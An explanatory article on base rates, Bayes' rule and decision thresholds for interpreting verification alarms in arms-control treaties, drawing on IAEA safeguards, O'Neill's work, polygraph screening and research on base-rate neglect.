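# Base Rates and the Meaning of an Alarm in Treaty Verification

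## What does a verification alarm tell an inspector?

Treaty verification is the work of checking whether states keep their arms control and disarmament agreements. A treaty may cap the number of missiles a state deploys, forbid nuclear test explosions, or require a state to keep its uranium and plutonium out of weapons. Governments seldom admit to a breach, so the other parties rely mostly on instruments, records and visits for evidence of compliance. *The START Proposal* (Lowenthal, 1982), a US Congressional Research Service paper on a planned missile treaty with the Soviet Union, distinguishes monitoring, the collection of data, from verification, in which officials assess the data, judge their significance and decide on a response.

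An alarm is a result from the verification system that counts as evidence of a violation, but it does not prove that one took place. Earthquakes can resemble explosions, scales drift, and clerks copy figures wrongly. The inspector, meaning the government or agency that receives the evidence and decides how to respond, therefore has to judge how likely it is that the inspected state has broken the treaty, given the alarm. That probability depends on both the accuracy of the system and how likely a violation was before the alarm.

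### Where alarms come from

*Verification*, a 1985 book from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes verification as a series of stages. A satellite photographs a missile base, or a seismograph records a tremor. Technicians make the raw record legible, and specialists analyse it. Then someone has to decide whether the event was a violation. Analysts commonly bring in information from other sources for this decision, because a single piece of evidence rarely settles the matter. In SIPRI's view, a satellite photograph or a seismic trace can at best identify suspicious activity.

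During the Cold War, the intelligence agencies of the United States and the Soviet Union did most of the monitoring. They used what the treaties call national technical means, which are satellites, antennas and other equipment that a state operates for itself. Most governments had nothing comparable. The Sea-Bed Treaty, which bans weapons of mass destruction from the ocean floor, gives every party the right to observe suspicious activity there, but SIPRI pointed out that only the two superpowers had the technology to reach the sea bed. Any other party that suspected a breach had to rely on one of them.

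Some evidence comes from international bodies. The main one is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors visit nuclear plants under agreements with the states concerned. Treaty partners may also admit each other's inspectors, as the United States and Russia did under New START, their 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons.

The type of alarm depends on the treaty. Under a ban on nuclear tests, it is typically a seismic signal that looks more like an explosion than an earthquake. Under a treaty that limits weapons, it may be a count that does not match the declared number. In a plant that handles nuclear material as powder, liquid or gas, it can be a discrepancy in the material accounts. The accountant adds what came in to the opening stock, then subtracts what went out and what remains. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) calls the difference "material unaccounted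 for". Because every measurement has some error, this difference is rarely exactly zero even when no one has diverted material, so the inspector has to judge whether it is too large for measurement error to explain.

A speck of dust can also raise an alarm. IAEA inspectors wipe surfaces with ultraclean cloth, and laboratories measure the isotopes (variants of an element that differ in mass) in single particles about a micrometre across. A particle of highly enriched uranium in a plant that declares only low enrichment needs an explanation, and one possibility is that somebody carried it in. The IAEA lists the cloth, the sampling kit, another sample, the sampling team and later handling as possible sources of contamination, so its procedures include swiping the team's hands and clothing before the team enters the site.

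A fused alarm combines data from several sensors or sources into one result. A faint tremor and a satellite image of fresh drilling might each be too weak to trigger an alarm alone, yet pass the threshold together. Huckett, Irvahn and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Arms Control Treaty Monitoring System Confidence*, developed a statistical framework at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States that merges data from the separate parts of a monitoring system. It starts from an assumed level of prior trust in the treaty partner and lets the inspector revise the conclusion as more data arrive. They studied how it behaved on simulated data streams.

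A true alarm does not necessarily mean that a government set out to cheat, since a violation is any breach of a treaty obligation, deliberate or not. SIPRI gives the example of CIA researchers who were found in 1975 to have hidden samples of biological toxins, against President Nixon's explicit order to destroy all such stocks so that the United States would comply with the Biological Weapons Convention. An alarm about those samples would have been correct, even though the president had ordered compliance. SIPRI also lists cases in which poor or misread information suggests a violation that never happened, and an alarm in such a case is false.

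### Two probabilities that are easy to confuse

Medical screening has the same structure. Suppose a clinic tests 1,000 people for a disease that 10 of them have. The test is positive for 9 of the 10 who are ill and for 99 of the 990 who are healthy. Four quantities describe this situation, and each has a counterpart in verification.

| Quantity | Meaning in verification | In the clinic |
|---|---|---|
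| Detection probability | Chance of an alarm, given that there is a violation | 9 of 10 ill people test positive: 90% |
| False-alarm probability | Chance of an alarm, given that there is no violation | 99 of 990 healthy people test positive: 10% |
| Prior | Probability of a violation before the alarm is taken into account | 10 of 1,000 people are ill: 1% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | Probability of a violation, given an alarm | 9 of 108 positive results are right: about 8% |

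The clinic takes its prior from a base rate, which is the frequency of the condition in some class of cases. Here, that class is everyone the clinic screens.

A patient with a positive result wants to know the PPV, but the maker of the test can supply only the detection probability and the false-alarm probability. A healthy person has a 10 per cent chance of a positive result, while a person with a positive result has a 99 in 108 chance, or about 92 per cent, of being healthy. These statements sound similar, but the first is about the 990 healthy people and the second is about the 108 people with positive results.

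Governments can make the same mistake. A minister told that a type of alarm occurs in only 1 per cent of cases when a state complies may wrongly conclude that a violation is 99 per cent certain. The 1 per cent applies only to complying states and does not show how common violators are. To find the probability that a state is in violation given an alarm (the PPV), the minister also needs the detection probability and the prior, which Bayes' rule combines with the 1 per cent.

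The clinic has two advantages over an inspector. It can usually find out later who was ill, so its estimate of the base rate improves with experience, whereas a suspected breach may stay unresolved for decades. Diseases also do not adapt to avoid detection, as a state might.

### The unit: an event, a site or a state in a year

All four probabilities need a unit. "The chance of a false alarm" has no definite value until the analyst specifies whether it refers to one seismic event, one plant, or one state over one year. The prior must refer to the same unit.

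Suppose a state has ten nuclear plants, and an inspector checks each plant's books every month with a test whose false-alarm probability is 1 per cent. That makes 120 tests a year. If the errors in the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm during the year is 1 − 0.99¹²⁰, or about 70 per cent.

Now suppose the inspector also believes there is a 1-in-100 chance that the state will divert material somewhere during the year. This prior covers all 120 monthly accounts, so it should be paired with the 70 per cent chance of at least one false alarm across them. Pairing it with the 1 per cent chance of a false alarm in a single test makes an alarm look like much stronger evidence than it is, because that counts 120 opportunities for a diversion but only one for a false alarm. To reason about a single test, the inspector needs a smaller prior. If a diversion would fall within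 just one of the 120 accounts, and each is equally likely, the prior for any one account is 1 in 12,000.

Under a test ban, the natural unit of analysis is often the single seismic event, because seismologists classify tremors one at a time. The prior is then the probability that a tremor of that size, in that place, is an explosion. A political judgement that a government is, say, 5 per cent likely to test a weapon this year cannot be used directly as this prior, because the country may have hundreds of tremors that year and at most one or two tests.

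### How the IAEA defines and sets the two error rates

The IAEA defines detection probability as "the probability of being able to identify an event of safeguards interest". Its example is the diversion of one "significant quantity" of nuclear material, roughly the amount needed for a first nuclear explosive. Each detection probability therefore applies to a specific violation, and a system with a high probability of detecting a large diversion may have a low probability of detecting a small one.

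Inspectors rarely measure every container in a store, so the probability has two components. The sample must include a container from which material is missing, and the measurement must then reveal the defect. For the first component the glossary gives a formula for the sample size n:

n = N(1 − β^(1/D))

Here N is the number of containers, D is the smallest number that a diverter would have to tamper with to obtain the target amount, and β is the chance that the sample misses all of them. If there are 100 containers and a diverter would have to empty five, a sample of 5 gives a detection probability of about 20 per cent, a sample of 13 gives about 50 per cent, and a sample of 37 gives about 90 per cent. The IAEA labels these levels low, medium and high. These figures hold only if the measurement never overlooks an emptied container, and the IAEA warns in its glossary that the probability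 actually achieved may be lower.

The IAEA defines the false-alarm probability as the probability that statistical analysis of the accounts and verification data indicates that "a quantity of nuclear material is missing when, in fact, no diversion has occurred". This is narrower than the general meaning because it covers only nuclear accounting. Inspectors choose the value before they run the test and generally set it low, such as at 1 per cent, to limit the number of spurious discrepancies they have to investigate.

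Raising the alarm limit reduces false alarms but makes thefts easier to miss. For material unaccounted for, the usual practice is to raise an alarm when the gap exceeds two or three standard deviations, where the standard deviation is a measure of the typical size of the measurement error. If errors follow the normal bell curve, an honest plant will exceed the limit of two standard deviations in about 4.6 per cent of its accounts and the limit of three in about 0.3 per cent. If an operator steals an amount equal to three standard deviations, the inspector will detect the theft 84 per cent of the time with a limit of two, but only half the time with a limit of three. To reduce both false alarms and missed thefts at once, the inspector has to measure better or gather more data.

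### Why one number cannot rate a system

American officials nonetheless graded verification on a single scale. Harold Brown, the US Secretary of Defense, described it in 1979, when the Senate was considering SALT II, a treaty with the Soviet Union on long-range nuclear weapons. O'Neill (1991) reports in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* that "high confidence" meant a 90 to 100 per cent chance of detecting a violation, "low" meant 10 to 50 per cent, and "very low" meant 0 to 10 per cent. Lowenthal, citing Brown's testimony, lists two further grades, "high moderate" and "moderate", which must cover the range between 50 and 90 per cent.

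On this scale, "high confidence" describes how often the system would catch a violator. It is easily mistaken for a claim that a particular alarm is probably true or that the other side is probably complying. Huckett and colleagues use "confidence" differently, to mean the quality of a statistical conclusion about compliance, and they distinguish this from the US State Department's confidence assessments.

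O'Neill, a political scientist and game theorist, objected to the scale because an inspector can get a perfect score by declaring a detection every time, however weak the evidence. Such a system never misses a violation, so its detection probability is 100 per cent. Its false-alarm probability is also 100 per cent, and O'Neill observes that the treaty would collapse. An alarm from this system carries no information, because it would occur whether or not there was a violation.

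O'Neill's second objection was that a single detection rate treats a marginal signal and an overwhelming one as the same "detection". He proposed plotting the detection probability against the false-alarm probability for every threshold the inspector might choose. Engineers call this a receiver operating characteristic, and O'Neill calls it an identification curve. His version counts accusations where the IAEA counts alarms, because in his model the inspector accuses whenever the evidence passes the threshold. For the theft of three standard deviations, two points on the curve are 4.6 per cent false alarms with 84 per cent detection, and 0.3 per cent with 50 per cent. The curve for a worthless system is a straight diagonal, because an alarm is equally likely whether or not there is a violation. If one system's curve lies wholly above and to the left of another's, the first system is better.

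The curve is harder to draw for some treaties than for others. Seismologists can build one from records of real explosions and earthquakes, although O'Neill cautions that no one tried to conceal those explosions. For limits on weapons, where much of the evidence rests on human judgement, he thought it more realistic to use the curve as an aid to clear thinking than as a basis for decisions.

Even an exactly known ROC curve does not determine the PPV, the probability that an alarm reflects a real violation. Two governments that use the same system have the same curve, but if one thought cheating was likely before the alarm and the other thought it very unlikely, they should reach different probabilities of a violation after the same alarm.

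## How likely is an alarm to be true when cheating is rare?

Suppose a verification system raises an alarm in 95 per cent of cases with a violation and 5 per cent of cases without one. An inspector applies it to 10,000 cases, each of which might be one state in one year or one seismic event, and 1 per cent of them are violations. This prior is an assumption, and a real inspector would have to base it on the historical record, political judgement or the inspected state's incentives.

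| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| No violation | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

The inspector receives 590 alarms, of which 95 are true, so the PPV is 95/590, or 16 per cent. Roughly five alarms in six are false, although the system gives the right result in 95 per cent of all cases. Complying cases outnumber violations 99 to 1, so the 5 per cent of complying cases that trigger an alarm outnumber the 95 per cent of violations that do.

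### Bayes' rule in two forms

The same calculation works for any numbers. Write p for the prior, d for the detection probability and f for the false-alarm probability. True alarms make up a share p × d of all cases, and false alarms make up a share (1 − p) × f. The PPV is the share of true alarms divided by the share of all alarms:

PPV = pd / [pd + (1 − p)f]

In the standard example this is 0.0095 / (0.0095 + 0.0495), which again gives 16 per cent. The formula is Bayes' rule.

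The rule is easier to use with odds, which compare the probability that something is true with the probability that it is false. A prior of 1 per cent corresponds to odds of 1 to 99. Dividing the share of true alarms by the share of false alarms gives:

PPV / (1 − PPV) = [p / (1 − p)] × [d / f]

The posterior odds (the odds of a violation after the alarm) equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, which in the standard example is 0.95/0.05, or 19. The alarm turns odds of 1 to 99 into odds of 19 to 99, which is a probability of 19/118, or about 16 per cent.

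The odds form separates the likelihood ratio, which for a given kind of violation depends on the system, from the prior odds, which depend on what the inspector had reason to believe beforehand. O'Neill, who applies the rule to treaty compliance, regards the likelihood ratio as the strength of the evidence from the verification system. By that measure the standard alarm is strong evidence, since it raises the probability of a violation sixteenfold. A violation remains unlikely only because it was very unlikely to begin with. An inspector can therefore believe, without contradiction, that an alarm is strong evidence of a violation and that the alarm is probably false.

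### How the PPV changes with the prior

The next table gives the PPV for four priors and three false-alarm probabilities. The detection probability is 0.95 throughout.

| Prior | False-alarm probability 5% (likelihood ratio 19) | 1% (likelihood ratio 95) | 0.1% (likelihood ratio 950) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.9% | 8.7% | 49% |
| 1% | 16% | 49% | 91% |
| 10% | 68% | 91% | 99% |
| 50% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |

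In the 5 per cent column, the PPV equals the system's advertised accuracy of 95 per cent only when the prior is 50 per cent. So anyone who takes a standard alarm to mean that a violation is 95 per cent likely is in effect assuming that the state was as likely to cheat as to comply.

Much more accurate systems have the same problem when the prior is lower. Stallings (2014), in *The Base Rate Fallacy*, a supplement to a computer security textbook, describes a hypothetical medical test that gives the right result for 99.9 per cent of both ill and healthy people. If 1 person in 100 has the disease, 9 per cent of the positive results are false, and this rises to 91 per cent if 1 person in 10,000 has it.

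An alarm is as likely true as false when the posterior odds are 1 to 1. The prior odds must then equal f/d, which means that:

p = f / (d + f)

For the standard example the break-even prior is 0.05/1.00, or 5 per cent, so an alarm is probably false if fewer than 1 case in 20 is a violation. With a false-alarm probability of 1 per cent the break-even prior is about 1.04 per cent, and with 0.1 per cent it is about 0.105 per cent. Two cells of the table show 49 per cent because their priors are just below these values. As a rule of thumb, when detection is nearly certain and violations are rare, an alarm is probably true only if the false-alarm probability is lower than the prior.

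Higher confidence requires a much larger likelihood ratio. A PPV of 90 per cent corresponds to posterior odds of 9 to 1, so an inspector with a 1 per cent prior needs a likelihood ratio of 9 × 99, or 891. With a detection probability of 0.95, that implies a false-alarm probability of about 0.1 per cent. Such a low figure is hard to establish by experience, because the system would have to produce no alarms in about 3,000 complying cases before the inspector could claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that the false-alarm probability was below 0.1 per cent.

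### Which error is worth reducing

Suppose engineers improve the standard system until it never misses a violation. The inspector now receives 100 true alarms instead of 95, but still receives 495 false ones, so the PPV rises only from 16.1 to 16.8 per cent. The likelihood ratio rises from 19 to 20, which is its maximum while the false-alarm probability stays at 5 per cent, because the detection probability cannot exceed 1.

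Reducing false alarms can raise the PPV without any such limit. If the detection probability stays at 0.95 and the false-alarm probability falls to 1 per cent, the 9,900 complying cases produce 99 false alarms and the PPV is 49 per cent. At 0.1 per cent, they produce about 10 and the PPV is 91 per cent.

An inspector may even be better off with a system that detects fewer thefts. Consider again a theft of three standard deviations from a nuclear plant, and suppose that 1 per cent of accounts conceal one. With an alarm limit of two standard deviations, the system catches 84 per cent of thefts, the likelihood ratio is about 18 and the PPV is about 16 per cent. Raising the limit to three standard deviations cuts detection to 50 per cent, but raises the likelihood ratio to about 185 and the PPV to about 65 per cent.

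These likelihood ratios are averages over all the readings beyond the limit, and the ratio for a single reading can be far from the average. If the errors follow the normal bell curve, an apparent loss of x standard deviations has a likelihood ratio of e^(3x − 4.5), which is the height of the curve for a theft divided by the height of the curve for an honest account. The ratio is 4.5 for a loss of exactly two standard deviations, 90 for three and about 1,800 for four. With a 1 per cent prior, the corresponding probabilities of theft are 4, 48 and 95 per cent. An official who hears only that the discrepancy exceeded two standard deviations cannot tell these cases apart, so the briefing should include the size of the discrepancy.

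### When several sensors agree

A fused alarm can have a much higher likelihood ratio than any of its components. If two sensors err independently, the inspector can multiply their ratios. Independence means that an alarm from one sensor makes an alarm from the other no more or less likely, both among violations and among complying cases. Two standard alarms then have a combined ratio of 19 × 19, or 361. Odds of 1 to 99 become 361 to 99, and the PPV is 78 per cent. The inspector can also calculate in stages, using the 16 per cent after one alarm as the prior for the next.

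The result depends on the rule for combining the sensors. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a scientific review of lie-detector tests for the US government, describes two common rules. In parallel testing, a positive result on any test makes the overall result positive. In serial testing, a case that passes one test is cleared, and only a case that fails goes on to another.

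Under the parallel rule, two independent standard sensors have a detection probability of 99.75 per cent and a false-alarm probability of 9.75 per cent. The likelihood ratio is about 10 and the PPV is 9 per cent, both worse than for one sensor alone. Under the serial rule, both sensors must raise an alarm. Detection falls to about 90 per cent, but the false-alarm probability falls to 0.25 per cent, so the likelihood ratio is 361.

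Real sensors often make the same mistakes. If a mine blast looks like a nuclear explosion on one seismograph, it may well look like one on another. Suppose that whenever the first sensor gives a false alarm, the second does so half the time instead of 5 per cent of the time, while it still detects 95 per cent of violations. The second alarm then contributes a ratio of only 0.95/0.5, or 1.9. The combined ratio is 36 and the PPV is 27 per cent. If the second sensor always repeats the first, the PPV stays at 16 per cent.

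Combining weak signals may not help enough either. A faint tremor with a likelihood ratio of 3 and an ambiguous satellite image with a ratio of 4 have a combined ratio of 12 at best, if they are independent, which is less than the ratio of one standard alarm. However many signals are combined, the resulting alarm is more likely true than false only if the combined likelihood ratio is large enough to outweigh the low prior odds of a violation.

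### What silence is worth

Most of the time a verification system raises no alarm, and this is evidence too. The likelihood ratio for silence is the chance of silence given a violation divided by the chance of silence given compliance:

(1 − d) / (1 − f)

In the standard example, the probability of no alarm is 0.05 when there is a violation and 0.95 when there isn't, a ratio of 1/19. Of the 9,410 cases without an alarm, 5 are violations, so the probability of a violation falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 1,900 when there is no alarm.

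The detection probability matters a great deal to the meaning of silence. Raising it from 0.95 to 1 barely changed the meaning of an alarm, but it would remove the five missed violations, so silence would prove compliance. When the detection probability is low, silence is weak evidence of compliance. Suppose a check has the IAEA's "low" detection probability, about 20 per cent, and never gives a false alarm. Any alarm would then prove a violation, but silence would lower a prior of 1 per cent only to 0.8 per cent.

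The prior also matters when there is no alarm. If an inspector thought a state 50 per cent likely to be cheating and a standard system raised no alarm, that probability would fall to 5 per cent. This is still five times the 1 per cent prior for an ordinary state that the system had not yet examined.

### A calculation for a workforce with few spies

The National Research Council worked through this arithmetic for the polygraph, which records heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions. The US Department of Energy was using it to screen staff at its laboratories for spies. The council imagined 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and a test with an accuracy index of 0.90, which it thought was higher than polygraphs could achieve in such screening. The index summarises the trade-off between detection and false alarms across all thresholds, and runs from 0.5 for guesswork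 to 1 for a perfect test. The council considered two thresholds for failing the test.

| Threshold | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | PPV | Chance that someone who passes is a spy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch most spies | 8 of 10 | 1,598 of 9,990 | 0.5% | about 1 in 4,200 |
| Set to spare loyal employees | 2 of 10 | 39 of 9,990 | 4.9% | about 1 in 1,200 |

At the threshold that catches most spies, about 200 loyal employees fail for every spy who does. At the stricter threshold about 20 do, but 8 of the 10 spies pass. The committee then applied the same test to 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty, and between 83 and 98 per cent of those who failed were guilty, depending on the threshold. The likelihood ratios are the same in both populations, about 5 at the sensitive threshold and 51 at the strict one, so failing the test is stronger evidence of guilt among the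 suspects only because a larger share of them were guilty to begin with.

The committee measured the burden of false alarms with a "false positive index", the number of false positives for each spy the test catches. In the notation of the odds form, the index is [(1 − p)/p] × [f/d]. For the same test, it is about 1,000 times as high when 1 person in 1,000 is a spy as when half are. The National Research Council concluded from such comparisons that the base rate matters far more than accuracy or the choice of threshold, which holds for the range of accuracy it considered plausible for lie detection. A treaty instrument with a false-alarm probability of 0.1 per cent or less can offset a much lower prior, as the right-hand column of the earlier table indicates.

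False alarms had already done damage. A commission on FBI security, which the committee cites, noted that the CIA had once accumulated several hundred unresolved polygraph cases and that the officers were in effect suspended, sometimes for years. The committee advised agencies that insisted on polygraph screening to treat a failed test only as a reason for detailed investigation, never as grounds for action against an employee. Doctors also sometimes screen for rare diseases with imperfect tests, but they usually have a more accurate follow-up test, and the committee found no such test for lying.

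The committee was also concerned about people who pass, because security officials widely believed that passing a polygraph "cleared" an employee. But at the strict threshold, passing lowers the chance that someone is a spy only from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,200. The committee judged that Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for 15 years, would probably have passed three such tests before he had done considerable damage.

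The example is simpler than treaty verification. Ten spies in 10,000 is an assumption, and the committee acknowledged that nobody can do more than set rough bounds on the true base rate in any screening programme. A treaty also covers far fewer states than a workforce has employees, although false alarms increase as an inspector watches more sites for longer.

### Do people neglect the prior?

In 1978 Casscells and colleagues asked physicians about a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000 and a test with a false-positive rate of 5 per cent. The physicians had to estimate the chance that a person with a positive result had the disease, knowing nothing about the person's symptoms. The answer is about 2 per cent, and the calculation is almost the same as the one for the top left cell of the table of PPVs. Johnson and Tubau (2015), in *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving*,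 report that 18 per cent of the physicians gave this answer and 45 per cent answered 95 per cent. The second group had apparently subtracted the false-positive rate from 100 and ignored the rarity of the disease. Psychologists call this error base-rate neglect or the base-rate fallacy.

Intelligence analysts, who often have to judge hypotheses from uncertain evidence, also make mistakes with such problems. Mandel (2015), in *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, tested 43 trainees at a Canadian military intelligence school before and after a short tutorial. The tutorial taught them to turn percentages into counts and arrange the counts in a tree that splits a whole population by whether the hypothesis is true, then splits each group by test result.

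In each test problem, a person belonged to either Group A or Group B, which were equally large. In one, 42 per cent of Group A and 2 per cent of Group B had a certain attribute, and the person had it. The probability that this person belonged to Group A is 95 per cent. Someone who confuses the chance of having the attribute given the group with the chance of belonging to the group given the attribute would answer 42 per cent for A and 2 per cent for B, which add up to 44 per cent instead of 100. Mandel therefore checked whether each trainee's two answers added up to 100 per cent. Leaving out three trainees who had mostly answered fifty-fifty, the share whose answers did so in all eight problems rose from 54 per cent before the tutorial to 83 per cent after it.

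Mandel's experiment had no control group, so practice on the first set of problems may have contributed to the improvement. The trainees took the second test immediately, so the experiment did not measure how long the effect lasted. Mandel points to earlier experiments by Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer, in which people who had learned to use counts did as well five weeks to three months later, while those who had learned the formula had forgotten much of it. More importantly for verification, every test problem had a prior of 50 per cent, so the experiment could show whether analysts confuse two conditional probabilities but not whether they neglect a low prior.

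Other work suggests that counts are better for explaining a single alarm, and odds for following a series of them. Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese (2025), in *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, gave 329 medical and psychology students the same medical problem both as counts and as odds with likelihood ratios, in random order. After one positive test, 36 per cent found the PPV from counts and 22 per cent from odds. After two positive tests, 5 per cent found it from counts and 11 per cent from odds. Since about nine students in ten failed on two tests even with odds, a government would be unwise to leave the calculation to an official's intuition in either format.

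### Objections to the base-rate fallacy

Neglect of the base rate seems to explain the physicians' answer of 95 per cent, but the wording of the question is another possible explanation. The question did not give the test's detection probability, so the physicians had to assume that the test caught nearly every case. Cosmides and Tooby later rewrote it with counts, stated that the test was always positive for the ill, and asked how many of the people who tested positive would have the disease. Johnson and Tubau report that 72 per cent answered correctly. They add that people who fail at such problems often report the base rate alone, which is hard to reconcile with a general tendency to ignore it.

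Another explanation is the confusion that Mandel tested for. In 2002 he and Villejoubert found that people violated Bayes' rule even when both hypotheses had a prior of 50 per cent, so there was no low prior to neglect. The size and direction of the errors were what one would expect from that confusion. Reminding an official who makes this mistake that cheating is rare may not help, because the official has answered a different question.

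Koehler (1996), in *The base rate fallacy reconsidered*, argued more broadly that the experiments do not support the claim that people routinely ignore base rates. People almost always use them to some extent, and they use them more when the base rates are reliable and more informative than the other evidence. He also objected to treating every departure from Bayes' rule as an error without checking whether the rule's assumptions held or what the person was trying to achieve. Base rates outside the laboratory are often ambiguous, unreliable and unstable, and psychologists had said little about how people should use them. The commentary *Throwing out the baby with the bathwater* (1996) agreed with much of this but defended both laboratory experiments and Bayes' rule as a standard of good judgement.

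Koehler's point about unstable base rates applies especially to treaties. The physicians were given the figure of 1 in 1,000 as a fact, whereas an inspector has to estimate the prior and may reasonably give little weight to a poor estimate. But an inspector who leaves out the prior and reports the standard alarm as 95 per cent reliable is still assuming a prior of 50 per cent, which for most treaty partners is probably harder to defend than a rough guess at a low figure. A more careful inspector would calculate the PPV for a range of plausible priors and see whether the conclusion changes.

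The experiments may also be a poor guide to how analysts perform at work. Mandel (2014), in *The psychology of Bayesian reasoning*, observed that most research in the field uses one type of problem, which gives subjects statistics about an imaginary situation. Analysts seldom receive evidence in that form. Mandel and Barnes found that real forecasts in strategic intelligence were well calibrated, meaning that events happened about as often as the forecasts implied. In the study of trainees, Mandel acknowledged that Bayes' rule had limited practical value for intelligence work as it stood, because most assessments use phrases such as "very likely" and few rest on evidence with a known error rate.

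## When does an alarm justify an accusation, a query or nothing?

An inspector who concludes that an alarm has a 16 per cent chance of being true still has to choose a response. The choice depends on the probability of a violation and on what the inspector would lose by each kind of mistake. At 16 per cent, a suspected late shipment notice may need only a note in the file, while a suspected hidden bomb programme may need urgent action.

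### Accusing or staying silent

Suppose the inspector can only accuse the state or do nothing. O'Neill attaches a value to each of the four possible outcomes.

| | The state has violated | The state has complied |
|---|---|---|
| The inspector accuses | V1 | V2 |
| The inspector does not accuse | V3 | V4 |

Let P be the probability of a violation in the light of all the evidence, which for a single alarm is the PPV. Accusing has an expected value of P × V1 + (1 − P) × V2, and silence has an expected value of P × V3 + (1 − P) × V4. In O'Neill's rule, the inspector accuses when the first sum is larger, which happens when:

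P × (V1 − V3) > (1 − P) × (V4 − V2)

The difference V1 − V3 is the cost of a missed violation, M: how much worse off the inspector is for staying silent when the state has broken the treaty. The difference V4 − V2 is the cost of a false accusation, F: how much worse off the inspector is for accusing a state that has complied. Solving for P gives the action threshold:

P > F / (F + M)

If a false accusation does 10 units of harm and a missed violation does 40, the threshold for accusing is 10/50, or 20 per cent. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two harms. An inspector who accuses at exactly 20 per cent accuses four complying states for every violator, and those four false accusations do as much harm as missing the one violation would. Criminal courts treat a wrongful conviction as the worse error, and the old maxim that ten guilty people should escape rather than one innocent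 person suffer implies a threshold of 10/11, or 91 per cent.

In the standard example, an alarm raises a prior of 1.3 per cent to 20 per cent. An inspector with a prior of 1 per cent reaches 16 per cent and stays silent, while one with a prior of 2 per cent reaches 28 per cent and accuses.

O'Neill separates ambiguity, which is uncertainty about what to believe, from ambivalence, which is uncertainty about what to do. Ambiguity is greatest when the probability of a violation is 50 per cent. Ambivalence is greatest at the action threshold, which is 20 per cent in this example, so the decision is hardest when the inspector thinks the state is probably innocent. At 50 per cent the inspector should accuse without much hesitation, despite being as unsure as possible about the facts.

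### Adding a query

O'Neill kept his model simple by leaving out "hedged accusations" of different strengths. But governments can take a step between silence and an accusation by making a query, in which they request clarification, data or an inspection without alleging a violation.

Doctors face a similar choice between treating a patient, ordering a test and doing neither. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, derived two thresholds for the probability of disease. Below the "testing" threshold the doctor should do neither, above the "test-treatment" threshold the doctor should treat without testing, and between the two the doctor should test. For an inspector, treatment corresponds to an accusation and a test to a query.

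Keep the costs of 10 for a false accusation and 40 for a missed violation. Suppose that a query costs 1 unit in effort and irritation, that it turns up evidence in 90 per cent of violations, and that it wrongly seems to confirm the suspicion in 5 per cent of cases where the state has complied. The inspector accuses if the query turns up evidence and drops the matter if it does not. Each response then has an expected cost:

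| Response | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40P |
| Query | 1 + 4P + 0.5(1 − P) = 1.5 + 3.5P |
| Accusation | 10(1 − P) |

The query's expected loss includes 4P because a query misses one violation in ten, at 40 units each, and 0.5(1 − P) because it leads to a false accusation in one complying case in twenty, at 10 units each. Doing nothing and making a query have the same expected loss when 40P = 1.5 + 3.5P, so P = 1.5/36.5, or 4.1 per cent. A query and an accusation have the same expected loss when 1.5 + 3.5P = 10 − 10P, so P = 8.5/13.5, or 63 per cent. Doing nothing is best when P is below 4.1 per cent, a query is best between 4.1 and 63 per cent, and an accusation is best above that.

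Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, restate Pauker and Kassirer's thresholds in a general form. With d and f for the query's own detection and false-alarm probabilities and c for its cost, they are:

Lower threshold = (fF + c) / (fF + dM)

Upper threshold = [(1 − f)F − c] / [(1 − f)F + (1 − d)M]

The standard alarm has a likelihood ratio of 19, so it raises a prior of about 0.23 per cent to the lower threshold and a prior of about 8.2 per cent to the upper one. The next table gives the expected loss from each response for three inspectors who receive the same alarm and have the same loss function but different priors.

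| Prior | Probability after the alarm | Cost of nothing | Cost of a query | Cost of an accusation | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.9% | 0.75 | 1.57 | 9.81 | Nothing |
| 1% | 16% | 6.44 | 2.06 | 8.39 | Query |
| 10% | 68% | 27.14 | 3.88 | 3.21 | Accusation |

In 10,000 cases like the one in the middle row, accusing after all 590 alarms would produce 495 false accusations. If the inspector instead queries after every alarm, the queries turn up evidence in about 86 of the 95 violations and about 25 of the 495 complying cases. The inspector then makes about 110 accusations, and 78 per cent of them are correct. The queries miss 9 or 10 violations, which make up about 2 per cent of the cases the inspector drops.

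These figures assume that errors in the query are independent of errors in the alarm. A follow-up with the same contaminated sampling kit, for example, would add little information.

Accusing at 68 per cent can be reasonable even when a query is available, because a query that turned up nothing would leave the probability at 18 per cent, only just below the 20 per cent at which the inspector would accuse. Above 70 per cent, even a query that turned up nothing would leave the probability above 20 per cent, so no answer could change the decision. A volume from the National Academies gives a similar medical case, in which the probability of disease is 98 per cent after an abnormal exercise test and 76 per cent after a normal one. Many physicians would conclude that such a test is not worth doing.

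The loss a query itself causes narrows the range of probabilities in which it is worth making. In the example, a query that caused no loss would be best between 1.4 and 70 per cent, and a loss of 1 unit narrows that range to between 4.1 and 63 per cent. If the loss were more than 6.8 units, a query would not be worth making at any probability. De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023) point out in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* that the loss from a test matters most just above the lower threshold, where a doctor may do better to wait and see.

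### What the two mistakes cost

The losses of 10 and 40 are invented, and governments do not publish theirs. The thresholds change considerably with the loss assigned to a missed violation.

| Cost of a missed violation (false accusation = 10) | Threshold with no query available | Do nothing below | Accuse above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 16% | 81% |
| 40 | 20% | 4.1% | 63% |
| 400 | 2.4% | 0.4% | 17% |

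For an inspector who puts the probability of a violation at 16 per cent, however, a query is the best response whenever the loss from a missed violation is between about 10 and about 430 units. Two officials whose estimates of that loss differ fortyfold within this range should therefore agree to ask a question first, provided that they share the same prior and have a good query that causes little loss itself.

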